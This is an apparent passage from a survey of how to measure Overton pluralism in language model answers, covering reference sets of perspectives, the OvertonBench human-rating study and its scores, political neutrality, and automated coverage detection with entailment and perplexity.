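Sorensen, Moore and colleagues define an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Either condition is enough, so a popular falsehood can qualify under the second. Suppose 30% of residents believe exhaust fumes are harmless. Medical evidence shows they are wrong, but 30% is a significant share, so their belief counts as reasonable. Applied literally, the rule would require an Overton-pluralistic answer to include it.

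The definition has two possible defences. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues introduce reasonable answers for questions that have no single established correct answer, which would exclude the question of whether fumes are harmful. They also allow extra restrictions imposed from above, for example on grounds of safety. The first defence doesn't help with the car ban, because the question of whether to ban cars has no correct answer but people's reasons rest on factual claims. A resident may oppose the ban because they think the fumes are harmless. A reference set of perspectives has to record that this stance is reasonable and that the reason for it is false.

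*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) classifies the issue before looking at the answers. An issue counts as "consensus" if law, science or ethical convention has broadly settled it within a region or worldwide, and as "pluralism" if differences in stance, belief or interests can lead to opposite conclusions. This keeps popular falsehoods off the list for questions that science has settled, provided the annotators treat the science as decisive. The car ban would count as a plural issue, however, so the false claim about fumes could still be listed as a perspective. Classifying each factual claim separately would work better but require many more judgments.

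The phrase "significant swaths" also doesn't specify how many people must hold a view, or in what population. Suppose a tenth of a city's residents live in the outer districts, and 40% of them, but nobody else, hold the "transit first" view. If a view needs at least 5% support to be included, a survey of the outer districts would include this one, but a survey of the whole city would exclude it because only 4% of all residents hold it. Wu and Bodhwani argue that any claim about pluralism must state whose views define success. All four of the Overton studies they counted used an aggregate population, and none compared countries or subgroups.

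### False balance

Coverage scores can also reward false balance, because every entry in the reference set adds the same amount to the score. For example, *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) concluded that leading American newspapers had distorted climate science by giving doubts about human-caused warming roughly as much attention as the scientific consensus. If the reference set contained both positions, an article balanced in this way would score two out of two, while an accurate article that left out the doubts would score one.

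Sorensen, Moore and colleagues cite this research as a warning about badly drawn Overton windows. They suggest stating the support or certainty for each position along with its content, but note that language models are poor at expressing certainty. A coverage score would not count this extra information, so it would need a separate measure.

Attribution also lets an answer report a false belief without endorsing it. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which is about storing conflicting claims in a database, gives the example "According to Archbishop Ussher, the Earth was created in 4004 BC". That statement is true even though Ussher's claim is false. An answer can likewise say that some residents think fumes are harmless. The paper also separates false claims from personal opinions, which evidence can neither support nor refute. If a reference set labelled its entries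 this way, a scorer could require a correction alongside any false claim. Attribution doesn't fix the proportions, though, and readers may still think a view is credible because an answer gives it a paragraph.

A model that writes the list might also invent an opposing view that hardly anyone holds. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues tested Kaleido on ten very bad and ten very good actions for which they could think of no sensible opposing case. Kaleido produced no values in favour of the bad actions and none against the good ones. They call this limited evidence, and the test doesn't cover the climate case, in which many people did hold the weakly supported view.

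### When the facts themselves are disputed

Some factual questions have several defensible answers because authorities disagree. Wikidata, the open database linked to Wikipedia, lists Loaita Cay in the South China Sea under Vietnam, though China and the Philippines also claim it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses Wikidata to test what models know, excludes this question. It also separates disputes from questions with several correct answers. For instance, the Cinémathèque de Tanger has three founders, so people who name different founders aren't disagreeing.

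In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* (2026), Fane and Surdeanu tested four language models on such disputes, using 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata. None of the models reliably acknowledged the dispute, and reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, did more harm than good. Perspective coverage can therefore matter even for a question that looks like a simple request for a fact. The reference set for Loaita Cay would have to list the claimants and the grounds for each claim, and a popularity poll would be a poor way to choose among them.

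Disputed facts can also be found in Wikipedia's edit history. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) searches controversial articles for edits that another editor immediately reversed, and extracts the pair of words in dispute. It discards pairs that involve anonymous editors to avoid vandalism, which may also remove some real disputes. This method finds disagreements that nobody wrote up as a debate, but it doesn't record the editors' reasons. *Blind Men and the Elephant* looks for conflicting accounts in little-read web documents and builds 1,094 questions from them. Conflicting documents are weaker evidence of a dispute than reversed edits, because one of the writers may have made a mistake.

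### Should a view held by 2% count as much as one held by 60%?

Coverage so far depends only on whether a perspective is present. A score can instead weight each perspective by its prevalence, the share of people who hold it. Suppose the survey of residents found that 60% hold the clean air view, 20% the trade view, 10% the street space view, 8% the transit first view and 2% the access view.

| Answer | Coverage | Coverage weighted by prevalence |
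|---|---|---|
| Answer A (clean air, access) | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Answer B (clean air, trade, access) | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Clean air only | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Everything except clean air | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The last two rows swap ranks depending on whether coverage is weighted. An answer that includes every view except the majority's scores well on plain coverage, though it is hard to defend as a picture of what residents think. With weighting, an answer that omits disabled access loses only 0.02, although disabled residents could lose the use of the centre altogether.

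The better choice depends on what the answer is for. Someone deciding how to vote needs to know the relevant arguments, and the access argument is no weaker just because few people have thought of it. A council official summarising a consultation also needs to know how many people hold each view. One answer can meet both needs by including the minority view and saying how many people hold it. The scorer then needs to report presence and prevalence separately, because a single weighted score hides whether the answer left out the view itself or how common it is.

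### When is the list complete?

Interview researchers face a similar problem when deciding how many interviews are enough. They usually stop at saturation, which Fofana, Bazeley and Regnault (2020), in *Applying a mixed methods design to test saturation for qualitative data*, define as the point at which the set of themes heard so far equals the set of all relevant themes. Nobody knows the full set of relevant themes, so in practice researchers stop when further interviews bring no new ones. A common method, from Guest, Namey and Chen's *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (2020), is to count the themes in a first batch of interviews, then count the new themes in each later run of interviews. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, which applies the method to care homes, gives the usual stopping point as a run in which the number of new themes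 is at most 5% of the number of themes in the first batch.

A small number of interviews can be enough. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one study of a fairly uniform group that reached saturation by the twelfth of 60 interviews, and another that needed 20 to 40 interviews for themes shared across sites in different cultures. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* points out that samples of this size find mainly the common views. If a share *p* of the population would mention a view, the chance that *n* randomly chosen people all fail to mention it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a view that 2% would mention, twelve interviews have a 78% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of hearing it at least once requires 149 interviews.

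The chance of finding a new theme also declines slowly in real survey data. In *Point of data saturation was assessed using resampling methods in a survey*, Tran, Porcher and colleagues (2016) simulated samples from patients' written answers about the burden of their treatment. After 30 patients, the next one had a 32% chance of adding at least one new theme. The chance was 24% after 50 patients and still 12% after 100.

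Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object to any attempt to identify a point of saturation in thematic analysis. The two lists of Covid themes give this objection some support, because a group that draws finer distinctions will keep finding new themes for longer. A claim that a list is complete therefore holds only at a stated level of detail.

### Estimating the perspectives nobody has mentioned yet

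Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once or twice. The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, is

*S* = *S*ₒ + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂),

where *S*ₒ is the number of species observed, *f*₁ the number seen exactly once and *f*₂ the number seen exactly twice. Many species seen only once suggest that others have narrowly escaped notice.

Suppose a survey finds 20 perspectives, of which eight came from one resident each and four from two residents each. The estimated total is 20 + 8²/(2 × 4) = 28, so eight perspectives are probably missing. An answer that expresses ten of the observed perspectives has a coverage of 10/20 = 0.50 against the list, but only 10/28 = 0.36 against the estimated total. The lower figure applies only if the answer contains none of the missing eight. If it contained two of them, its coverage would be 12/28 =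 0.43, and a scorer using the list would wrongly count both against its validity.

To derive the formula, suppose that perspective *i* comes up λᵢ times in an average survey, and that the number of mentions follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. The chance of no mention is exp(−λᵢ), the chance of one is λᵢ exp(−λᵢ), and the chance of two is λᵢ² exp(−λᵢ)/2. Adding these chances over all perspectives gives the expected values of *f*₀ (the number never mentioned), *f*₁ and *f*₂. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that, for these expected values, *f*₁² is at most *f*₀ × 2*f*₂, so *f*₀ is at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). They are equal only if all perspectives are equally common. Chao1 is therefore best read as a minimum, and 28 may be too low.

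Clustering errors can push the estimate the other way. Suppose two of the eight perspectives mentioned once are the same perspective in different words. Merging them leaves 19 perspectives, with six mentioned once and five mentioned twice, and the estimate falls from 28 to 19 + 36/10 = 22.6. One missed restatement therefore adds more than five perspectives to the estimate. Software that finds only half of the equivalent pairs, as BERT did on Perspectrum, would make the estimate nearly useless.

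The related Good–Turing method estimates how common the missing perspectives are. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) explains that the unseen species' share of the whole community is about equal to the share of the sample made up of species seen once. If the residents made 100 mentions in total, the eight single mentions would put the unseen perspectives at about 8% of what people say, even though they make up over a quarter of all perspectives. An incomplete list therefore matters much more for plain coverage than for a weighted score.

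Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied estimates of this kind to nine language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They sampled each model many times, removed invalid answers where correctness mattered, grouped equivalent answers into clusters, and counted how often each cluster appeared. They then used a smoothed version of the Good–Turing method to predict how many new clusters would appear in a sample 100 times as large. Most of their tests concerned knowledge, such as how many mathematical theorems or diseases a model can name. GPT-3.5 named more different theorems than GPT-4o (868 to 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 to 1,189).

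Two of the tests used open-ended prompts, one asking for a possible application of language models and the other for a dream job. Each model answered each prompt 1,000 times. Most models gave about 23% of their estimated total of distinct answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, gave 696 distinct applications out of an estimated 3,013. The estimated totals are much less certain than the counts. Li and colleagues checked their method by hiding part of the theorem and disease data and predicting what it contained. The predictions were accurate for samples up to three times as large as the visible part, but the reported totals extrapolate much further. The 23% ratio was also nearly the same for very different models, so it may partly reflect the method.

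These figures estimate what a model could output, and its unseen answers need not match anything that people believe. Fofana and colleagues report that Tran and colleagues applied the ecological approach to people's answers, extrapolating the number of themes in surveys with open questions. Fofana and colleagues caution that such techniques have needed more than 100 interviews. Neither BeRDS nor ValuePrism includes such an estimate, and one would be hard to add because the calculation needs a record of how many people independently expressed each perspective. Open survey answers and public comments can provide that record, but the estimate covers only the population sampled. If the council surveyed people on the pavements of the city centre, the estimate would not cover the views of residents who already find it too hard to get there.

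## Do people who hold a view find it in the answer?

Line 3 of Answer B, "Disabled residents need their cars", matches the access perspective in the residents' survey, so a scorer working from the list would count it. But a resident who cannot walk to the bus stop might feel that the line misses their point. To build OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 Americans how well answers from eight language models represented their opinions. They grouped the participants by viewpoint and counted the groups that felt represented.

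### The OvertonScore

For a question *x*, *W(x)* is again the set of reasonable answers, and *M(x)* is the model's response. A viewpoint *y* counts as covered if most of the people who hold it feel that the response represents their view. Coverage is then

Coverage(*M*, *x*) = (1/|*W(x)*|) × Σ 1{*y* ∈ *M(x)*},

where |*W(x)*| is the number of viewpoints, the sum runs over all of them, and 1{*y* ∈ *M(x)*} is 1 for a covered viewpoint and 0 for any other. The OvertonScore is the average coverage over a set *X* of *n* questions:

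OvertonScore(*M*, *X*) = (1/*n*) × Σ Coverage(*M*, *x*ᵢ).

A model that satisfied every group on every question would score 1. A weighted version of the score adds up the shares of participants who hold the covered viewpoints.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate both versions with a question about whether the US government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, for which they found six viewpoints. Suppose an answer covers two of them. One, held by about 61% of participants, is that stricter laws would reduce violence. The other, held by about 5%, accepts some regulation but affirms gun rights. The unweighted coverage is 2/6 = 0.33, and the weighted coverage is 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66.

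The paper presents this as a hypothetical case, but the figures match the actual result for OpenAI's o4-mini. The other seven models scored zero on this question, so none of them satisfied even the 61% who wanted stricter laws. It seems unlikely that all seven left out the case for stricter laws, so the ratings may depend on more than whether a view appears in the answer.

### What the participants did

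The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and matched the sample to the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three randomly chosen questions out of 60, so about 60 people answered each question. For every question, they did three things:

1. They wrote their own opinion in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read the eight models' answers in random order and rated each one on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" The scale ran from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
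3. They voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

This produced 28,992 ratings (1,208 × 3 × 8), which the team also used to test whether a judge model can predict how people will rate an answer.

Fifteen of the questions are political and come from Model Slant, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of perceived political bias. Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran a pilot with 100 people on all 30 Model Slant questions and dropped those on which nearly everyone agreed, most people chose a neutral stance, or people cared very little. The other 45 come from PRISM, a dataset of prompts by people in many countries, and concern values and everyday life. They include whether there is life after death and whether hard work is the best way to succeed. A few fit the idea of a perspective poorly, such as whether aliens exist and how to tactfully remind a friend about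 an unpaid loan of £100.

### Grouping people by their votes

To count viewpoints, the researchers clustered the participants by their votes, using a method adapted from the consultation platform Polis. Each person is represented by a row with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree, 0 for neutral and a blank for every statement they didn't vote on. The algorithm never fills in the blanks, which make up most of the row, and compares two people only on statements they both voted on. It also scales the distances to correct for differences in how much people voted. If there are *d* statements and a person voted on *dᵢ* of them, the factor is √(*d*/*dᵢ*), which is about 2.6 for someone who voted on 10 out of 70. Without this scaling, people with few votes would appear close to the average.

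Ordinary k-means uses a fixed number of clusters. It assigns each person to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The Polis version starts with a maximum number of clusters and adjusts the number as it goes, splitting off people who are far from every centre and merging clusters that are very similar.

The researchers chose this method's settings using the silhouette score. For one person, let *a* be the average distance to others in the same cluster and *b* the average distance to people in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*). It is close to 1 for someone deep inside a well-separated cluster, near 0 for someone on a boundary, and negative for someone closer to another cluster. For each question, the researchers tried 54 combinations of settings with five random starts each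 and kept the clustering with the highest silhouette.

The average silhouette over all questions was 0.38. Poole-Dayan and colleagues call this moderate separation, with some overlap between neighbouring groups. They also checked how people voted on statements from inside and outside their own cluster:

| | Agree | Disagree | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from the same cluster | 84.9% | 5.8% | 9.2% |
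| Statements from other clusters | 49.0% | 37.7% | 13.2% |

Some of the contrast is built in, because this check uses the same votes that formed the clusters. It is therefore weaker evidence that the clusters are real viewpoints than Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who consider it strong, take it to be. People also agreed with about half of the statements from other clusters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the method may separate viewpoints that differ only subtly, which is the problem of grain again.

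The votes are also sparse. If 60 people each vote on ten of about 70 statements at random, any two of them will have, on average, only one or two statements in common. Some people voted on more than ten, and a cluster centre combines many people's votes, so the clustering draws on more data than a comparison between two people would. But a few unusual votes could still place someone in a cluster of their own.

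Some clusters contain only one person, which the settings allowed. On the question about conversion therapy for gay people, the algorithm found 13 viewpoints among 61 people. The published shares imply that two clusters together contained 50 people and the other 11 contained one person each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer covered the two larger clusters, so it satisfied groups containing 82% of participants, but its unweighted coverage was only 2/13 = 0.15.

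Single-person clusters can also hide large differences between models. On a question about whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of the eight viewpoint clusters, for a coverage of 0.50. Claude's four clusters contained 4 of the 59 people, while Llama's contained 51.

The first author, Elinor Poole-Dayan, writes that she wanted clusters fine enough to capture true minority views, but not so fine that majority views would split up and dominate the score. A cluster of one may be a true minority view or a chance result of ten votes, and both count the same in the score. One person in 60 is too few to show the public support that can make a view reasonable. A sample of 60 also has about a 30% chance of missing a view that 2% of people hold.

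Wu and Bodhwani suggest defining a separate set of viewpoints for each population group instead of one set for everyone. In OvertonBench, dividing the 60 people by party would leave too few in each group to define viewpoints by clustering. The benchmark also has no validity score, so an answer that adds invented views is not penalized unless participants rate it lower for them.

### How the eight models scored

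The table gives adjusted scores, from a regression that accounts for some questions being harder than others.

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted | 15 political questions | 45 values questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
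| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues give a range of 0.35 to 0.41 for the first column. The unadjusted scores cover a slightly wider range, from 0.347 to 0.433. A typical answer satisfied well under half of the viewpoints. Most differences between models are small. Only Gemma's unweighted score differs significantly from the average (*p* = 0.016), and DeepSeek V3's lead could easily be chance (*p* = 0.18). On the weighted score, DeepSeek V3 is significantly above average and Gemma significantly below it. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores describe an earlier generation of models.

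An answer that covered exactly one viewpoint on every question would have an OvertonScore of 0.169, and every model scored more than twice that. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, at 0.530. The other seven models satisfied fewer people, by this measure, than such an answer would.

The researchers also pooled the models, counting a viewpoint as covered if at least one of the eight answers covered it. Pooled coverage was 0.687, or 0.768 when weighted, so no model covered the remaining 31% of viewpoints. The pooled figure probably overestimates what one combined answer could achieve, because each group had eight chances to give a high rating, and a cluster of one person needed only a single rating of 4. People also rated each answer separately, and someone who felt represented by an answer might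 feel less so after another model's arguments were added.

### Why the ranking depends on the questions

On the political questions, o4-mini scored significantly above average and DeepSeek V3 significantly below. The order reversed on the values questions, where both differences from average were again significant. The reversal was even sharper in the weighted scores, with DeepSeek V3 rising from 0.269 on political questions to 0.617 on values questions and o4-mini falling from 0.540 to 0.468.

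The number of viewpoints explains little of this. Across all models, coverage correlated only weakly with the number of viewpoints (−0.17). The political questions had more viewpoints (9.6 on average, against 7.1), which may partly explain why most models scored lower on them, but not why two models changed places.

With only 15 questions, a few may greatly affect the scores. On both gun control and climate policy, o4-mini was the only model that satisfied the majority group. Without those two questions, its weighted lead over the runner-up, Llama 3.3, shrinks from 0.14 to about 0.05, according to the published results for each question.

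The overall winner also changed as the study grew. Poole-Dayan and colleagues ranked o4-mini first in a workshop version with 100 people and 30 questions, but fifth of eight in the final version. The final version had more people, grouped them differently and included 45 questions on values, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed. They conclude that no model is the most pluralistic across all domains, and the reversal supports this. An overall ranking mostly reflects the choice to include three values questions for every political one.

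### Coverage and political neutrality

Because 15 of the questions come from Model Slant, the researchers could compare coverage with perceived political bias. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models head to head and judged their partisan slant. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

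Across models, neutrality and coverage had a correlation of −0.41. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest coverage, and it was also the second most slanted model in Model Slant's ranking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues see a potential trade-off between neutrality and pluralism. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) treats the correlation as proof that pluralism cannot be reduced to safe, centrist answers.

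The correlation can't support such a strong claim. It rests on 15 questions and on the seven models in the team's scatter plot, which omits DeepSeek V3. With seven data points, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relationship could be strongly negative, absent or moderately positive. The conceptual distinction doesn't depend on the correlation, because a response can favour neither party and still leave out most of the reasons people have.

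A worked example on Poole-Dayan and colleagues' poster suggests how an answer could be both slanted and highly rated. The question was whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. The poster shows three groups: 49 people who wanted strict rules, three who wanted to balance regulation against economic impact, and eight who thought regulation unnecessary. o4-mini's answer, that strict rules protect health and that long-term gains outweigh the initial costs, covered only the group of 49. Llama 4 Maverick's answer, which recommended a balanced approach, covered only the group of three.

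Both answers have an unweighted coverage of 0.33, but the weighted scores are 49/60 = 0.82 for o4-mini and 3/60 = 0.05 for Llama. (The full results list a fourth viewpoint, apparently from one person, which lowers the unweighted coverage to 0.25.) o4-mini's answer takes the majority's side, and the majority felt represented, but the answer is not broad at all by the definition of Overton pluralism. Llama's compromise didn't satisfy the people on either side of it.

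Neutral answers may therefore score badly on representation because they are noncommittal. The abstract of the Model Slant paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), reports that models instructed to be neutral expressed more ambivalence, and that users then saw them as more neutral. An ambivalent answer could favour neither party and still leave people with firm opinions feeling unrepresented. An answer that sets out both cases in full might do better on both representation and neutrality.

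Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested answers of this kind. They define a neutral answer as one that gets as much approval as possible from opposing groups while keeping approval equal between them. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 controversial issues. Some answers were the models' defaults, some argued for one side, and some were balanced, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged reasonable disagreement. Approval ran from 0 to 1:

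| Type of answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On 60% of the issues, the balanced answer came closest to the researchers' definition of neutrality, compared with 15% for the next best type. On average, each side's approval of it was less than 10% lower than for an answer that simply agreed with them. An answer can therefore include two opposing views and be neutral in this sense. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26% lower. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people disapproving of including the other side at all. The study covers only two sides per issue, so it doesn't show what would happen with six viewpoints.

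### Representation or approval?

A rating of how well an answer represents someone's perspective could reflect whether the answer includes that perspective, states it fairly, or agrees with it. Stray and colleagues' results suggest that people don't separate these judgments well. Their participants rated each answer on several statements, including "This AI response includes my view", "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". All the ratings had moderate to strong positive correlations with one another. Stray and colleagues conclude that the statements measure a single thing, which they describe as ideologically motivated approval.

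Participants also explained what they liked or disliked, and a language model sorted their comments by reason. The table shows how often three of the reasons came up in comments on highly rated answers. A comment could give several reasons.

| Reason for liking the answer | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and concise | 82% | 87% | 72% |
| Respectful, neutral tone | 75% | 78% | 88% |
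| States the user's view accurately | 25% | 32% | 16% |

People mentioned clarity and tone far more often than an accurate statement of their own view. Their comments concerned the answer as a whole, so this doesn't prove that tone raised their ratings of inclusion. Still, people might well give a low representation rating to a rude or rambling answer that included their view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effects of verbosity and hedging to future work. Stray and colleagues reduced such effects by limiting their answers to about 150 words and removing most formatting.

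To separate inclusion from approval, researchers could edit one answer at a time, for example by changing the tone but keeping the arguments, or by adding an opposing paragraph. Neither edit removes a view, so a missing view couldn't explain a drop in the rating. The wording of the prompt also matters when software does the rating. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reuses OvertonBench but has the judge assess whether an answer includes a perspective, instead of whether a particular user would feel represented.

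Stray and colleagues criticise the OvertonScore for always improving as an answer includes more perspectives, although a new perspective can reduce another group's approval and a longer answer is harder to read. The criticism holds for the formula if coverage means that a view is present. It applies less to the human study, because participants who disliked an added perspective or a longer text could give a lower rating, and their group might then no longer count as covered. This makes the ratings a poor test of whether a view is present, but they can reflect drawbacks that a checklist would miss.

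The ratings may also depend on how fully an answer explains a view. Suppose residents with the access view give Answer A a 5, because it explains the distance to the bus stop and the price of taxis, and give Answer B's single line a 3. If the residents with the clean air and trade views also gave B's short lines a 3, B would cover no perspectives in a study like OvertonBench, despite matching three in the survey.

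### How high is a rating of 4?

A view is defined as covered if most people who hold it feel represented. In practice, the benchmark averages the group's ratings and counts the view as covered if the average is at least 4, or "mostly represented". These two rules can give different results. If five people give ratings of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, a majority feel mostly represented, but the average is only 3.6, so the view counts as uncovered.

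The opposite error, passing a group in which no majority gave a 4 or 5, can occur only when the group splits exactly in half. Suppose a share *p* of the group gives a 4 or 5 and everyone else gives 3 or less. The highest possible average is 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2*p*, which reaches 4 only if *p* is at least one half. Apart from ties, then, the benchmark's rule can only lower a model's score relative to the majority test. Poole-Dayan and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could calculate how large the effect is.

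Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested other thresholds for the average, from 3.6 to 3.9, and compared the resulting rankings with the original using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For the full set of questions, the median was 0.64 for unweighted scores and 0.71 for weighted ones. With eight models, a correlation of 0.64 means that about five of the 28 pairs changed order. The top three models stayed the same, and the rankings within each question set were steadier, with medians from 0.84 to 0.93. They call the ranking highly robust, which seems generous for the full set, given that the threshold moved by at most 0.4 points. They didn't test any threshold above 4.

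A stable ranking is also little evidence of whether the scores themselves are low. A lower threshold can only raise coverage or leave it unchanged, and Stray and colleagues' data suggest that an average of 4 is hard to reach. Converted to a scale from 1 to 5, conservatives' approval averaged about 3.96 for answers that gave only their side and 3.72 for balanced answers. Liberals' approval averaged about 4.00 and 3.76. Approving of an answer is different from feeling represented by it, and people on the same side can hold different views. But if ratings of representation were similar, an answer with a paragraph for each side would average below 4 with both groups and count as covering neither side.

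## How well can software detect that a perspective is covered?

OvertonBench needed 1,208 people to rate eight models, and a developer comparing dozens of training runs can't repeat that for each one. Most studies therefore use software to decide which perspectives an answer covers. Wu and Bodhwani define the two scores that depend on these decisions. If *R* is the reference set and *P* is the set of perspectives in the answer, then

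Coverage = |*P* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|

Validity = |*P* ∩ *R*| / |*P*|.

To find the overlap *P* ∩ *R*, software must compare meanings, because an answer rarely uses the same words as the reference set. It must also recognise when the answer repeats a perspective in different words, or *P* will be too large. The table gives both scores for the two answers about the car ban.

| Answer | Items in the answer | Matches | Coverage | Validity |
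|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| B, restatements merged | 4 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| B, not merged, every matching line counts | 6 | 5 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| B, not merged, each perspective counts once | 6 | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

If restatements aren't merged, B's validity rises to 0.83 when every matching line counts, because the one line that nobody in the survey supports becomes a smaller share of the answer. Three more lines about clean air would raise it to 8/9, or 0.89. The other rule lowers validity to 0.50 because it penalises a repeated line as heavily as an invented one. Coverage doesn't change as long as several lines can match the same perspective.

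Detection errors also change measured coverage. Suppose the software recognises 80% of the perspectives that an answer expresses and wrongly finds 10% of those it lacks. If true coverage is *c*, the expected score is 0.8*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*). This gives 0.38 for A, whose true coverage is 0.40, and 0.52 for B, whose true coverage is 0.60. The gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14, but B's expected score is still higher.

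Detection errors that vary between answers are worse than uniform errors because they can change how the answers rank. Many detectors compare a perspective with each sentence and accept any match, so longer answers have more chances of a false match. If each sentence has an independent 2% chance of falsely matching a given absent perspective, an answer with ten sentences has an 18% chance of at least one false match, and an answer with forty has a 55% chance.

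### Entailment models

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) used an entailment model to score a system that combines several language models. Six small models, each trained on news or social media with a particular political leaning, comment on a situation, and a larger model summarises their comments in one response. The situations came from ValuePrism, a dataset in which GPT-4 had listed the values relevant to each situation. The entailment model estimated the percentage of those values that each response reflected.

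The system improved coverage by 68.5% on average, but coverage was low to begin with. With ChatGPT as the larger model, responses covered 29% of the listed values, rising to 38% after the researchers added small models trained on cultural texts from different continents. With Llama 2 13B, coverage rose from 15% to 25%.

These low percentages could mean that the responses were narrow or that the detector missed values they did express. Entailment is a demanding test. In the residents' survey, the clean air perspective is that exhaust fumes harm the people who live and work in the centre. Line 1 of Answer B, "A ban would clean up the air", doesn't strictly imply this, though a reader would easily match the two. A strict entailment model would also miss views that an answer attributes to other people. "Some residents fear that shops would lose trade" implies that some residents have this fear,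 but not that shops would lose trade.

Elinor Poole-Dayan initially planned to use entailment for OvertonBench and tried to reproduce earlier results with it. In the appendix to her team's paper, she writes that she found the method "fundamentally ill-suited" to the task because it failed on longer texts and couldn't handle sentences with several claims. The team considered having a language model split every sentence into single claims, but decided it wasn't worth the effort and asked people for ratings instead. She gives no error rates, so her conclusion is based on informed experience rather than a reported measurement.

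To cover a perspective, a response must imply it. Feng and colleagues tested the reverse when they checked whether the larger model used the small models' comments. They counted a comment as covered if it implied at least one sentence in the response, and on average 51.2% of comments passed. A vague sentence such as "this situation affects people differently" could follow from many comments without conveying what any of them said.

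There is better evidence that entailment scores can compare systems. Feng and colleagues also had five people choose which of two responses better reflected pluralistic values, and their choices agreed moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Modular Pluralism beat simply prompting a model for diverse views in the human judgments, GPT-4's judgments and the entailment scores. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) tested health questions and found that simple prompting was ahead on all three measures. The entailment scores therefore matched people's overall preference in both studies, even though the winner changed. But a choice between two responses doesn't show whether the detector was right about any particular value.

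### DebateQA and the probability of a reference answer

*DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) measures how likely each reference answer is under a language model given the answer being scored, instead of making yes-or-no decisions about perspectives.

Their dataset contains 2,941 debatable questions, such as whether birth order influences personality. For each question they retrieved three to five documents from web domains they considered trustworthy, including .edu, .org and .gov. GPT-4 extracted points of view from the documents and expanded each one into a longer explanation. A point of view and its explanation form a "partial answer". Three annotators checked the partial answers, and the researchers removed 767 that at least two found substandard.

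The score is based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text *Y* of *N* tokens (words or parts of words) that follows a text *X*, perplexity is

PPL(*Y* | *X*) = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log P(*y*ᵢ | *X*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)).

If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. If it predicts every token with certainty, the perplexity is 1, the lowest possible value. In DebateQA, *X* is the answer being scored followed by "Please restate", and *Y* is a partial answer. An answer that already contains the partial answer's content should make it easier to predict. The total score, called Perspective Diversity, is

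P.D. = Σ PPL(partial answerᵢ | answer, "Please restate"),

and a lower score is better. The published scores seem to be averages instead of sums. The number of partial answers removed implies nearly four per question, so a sum would normally be close to 4 or higher, but GPT-4o scored 3.07.

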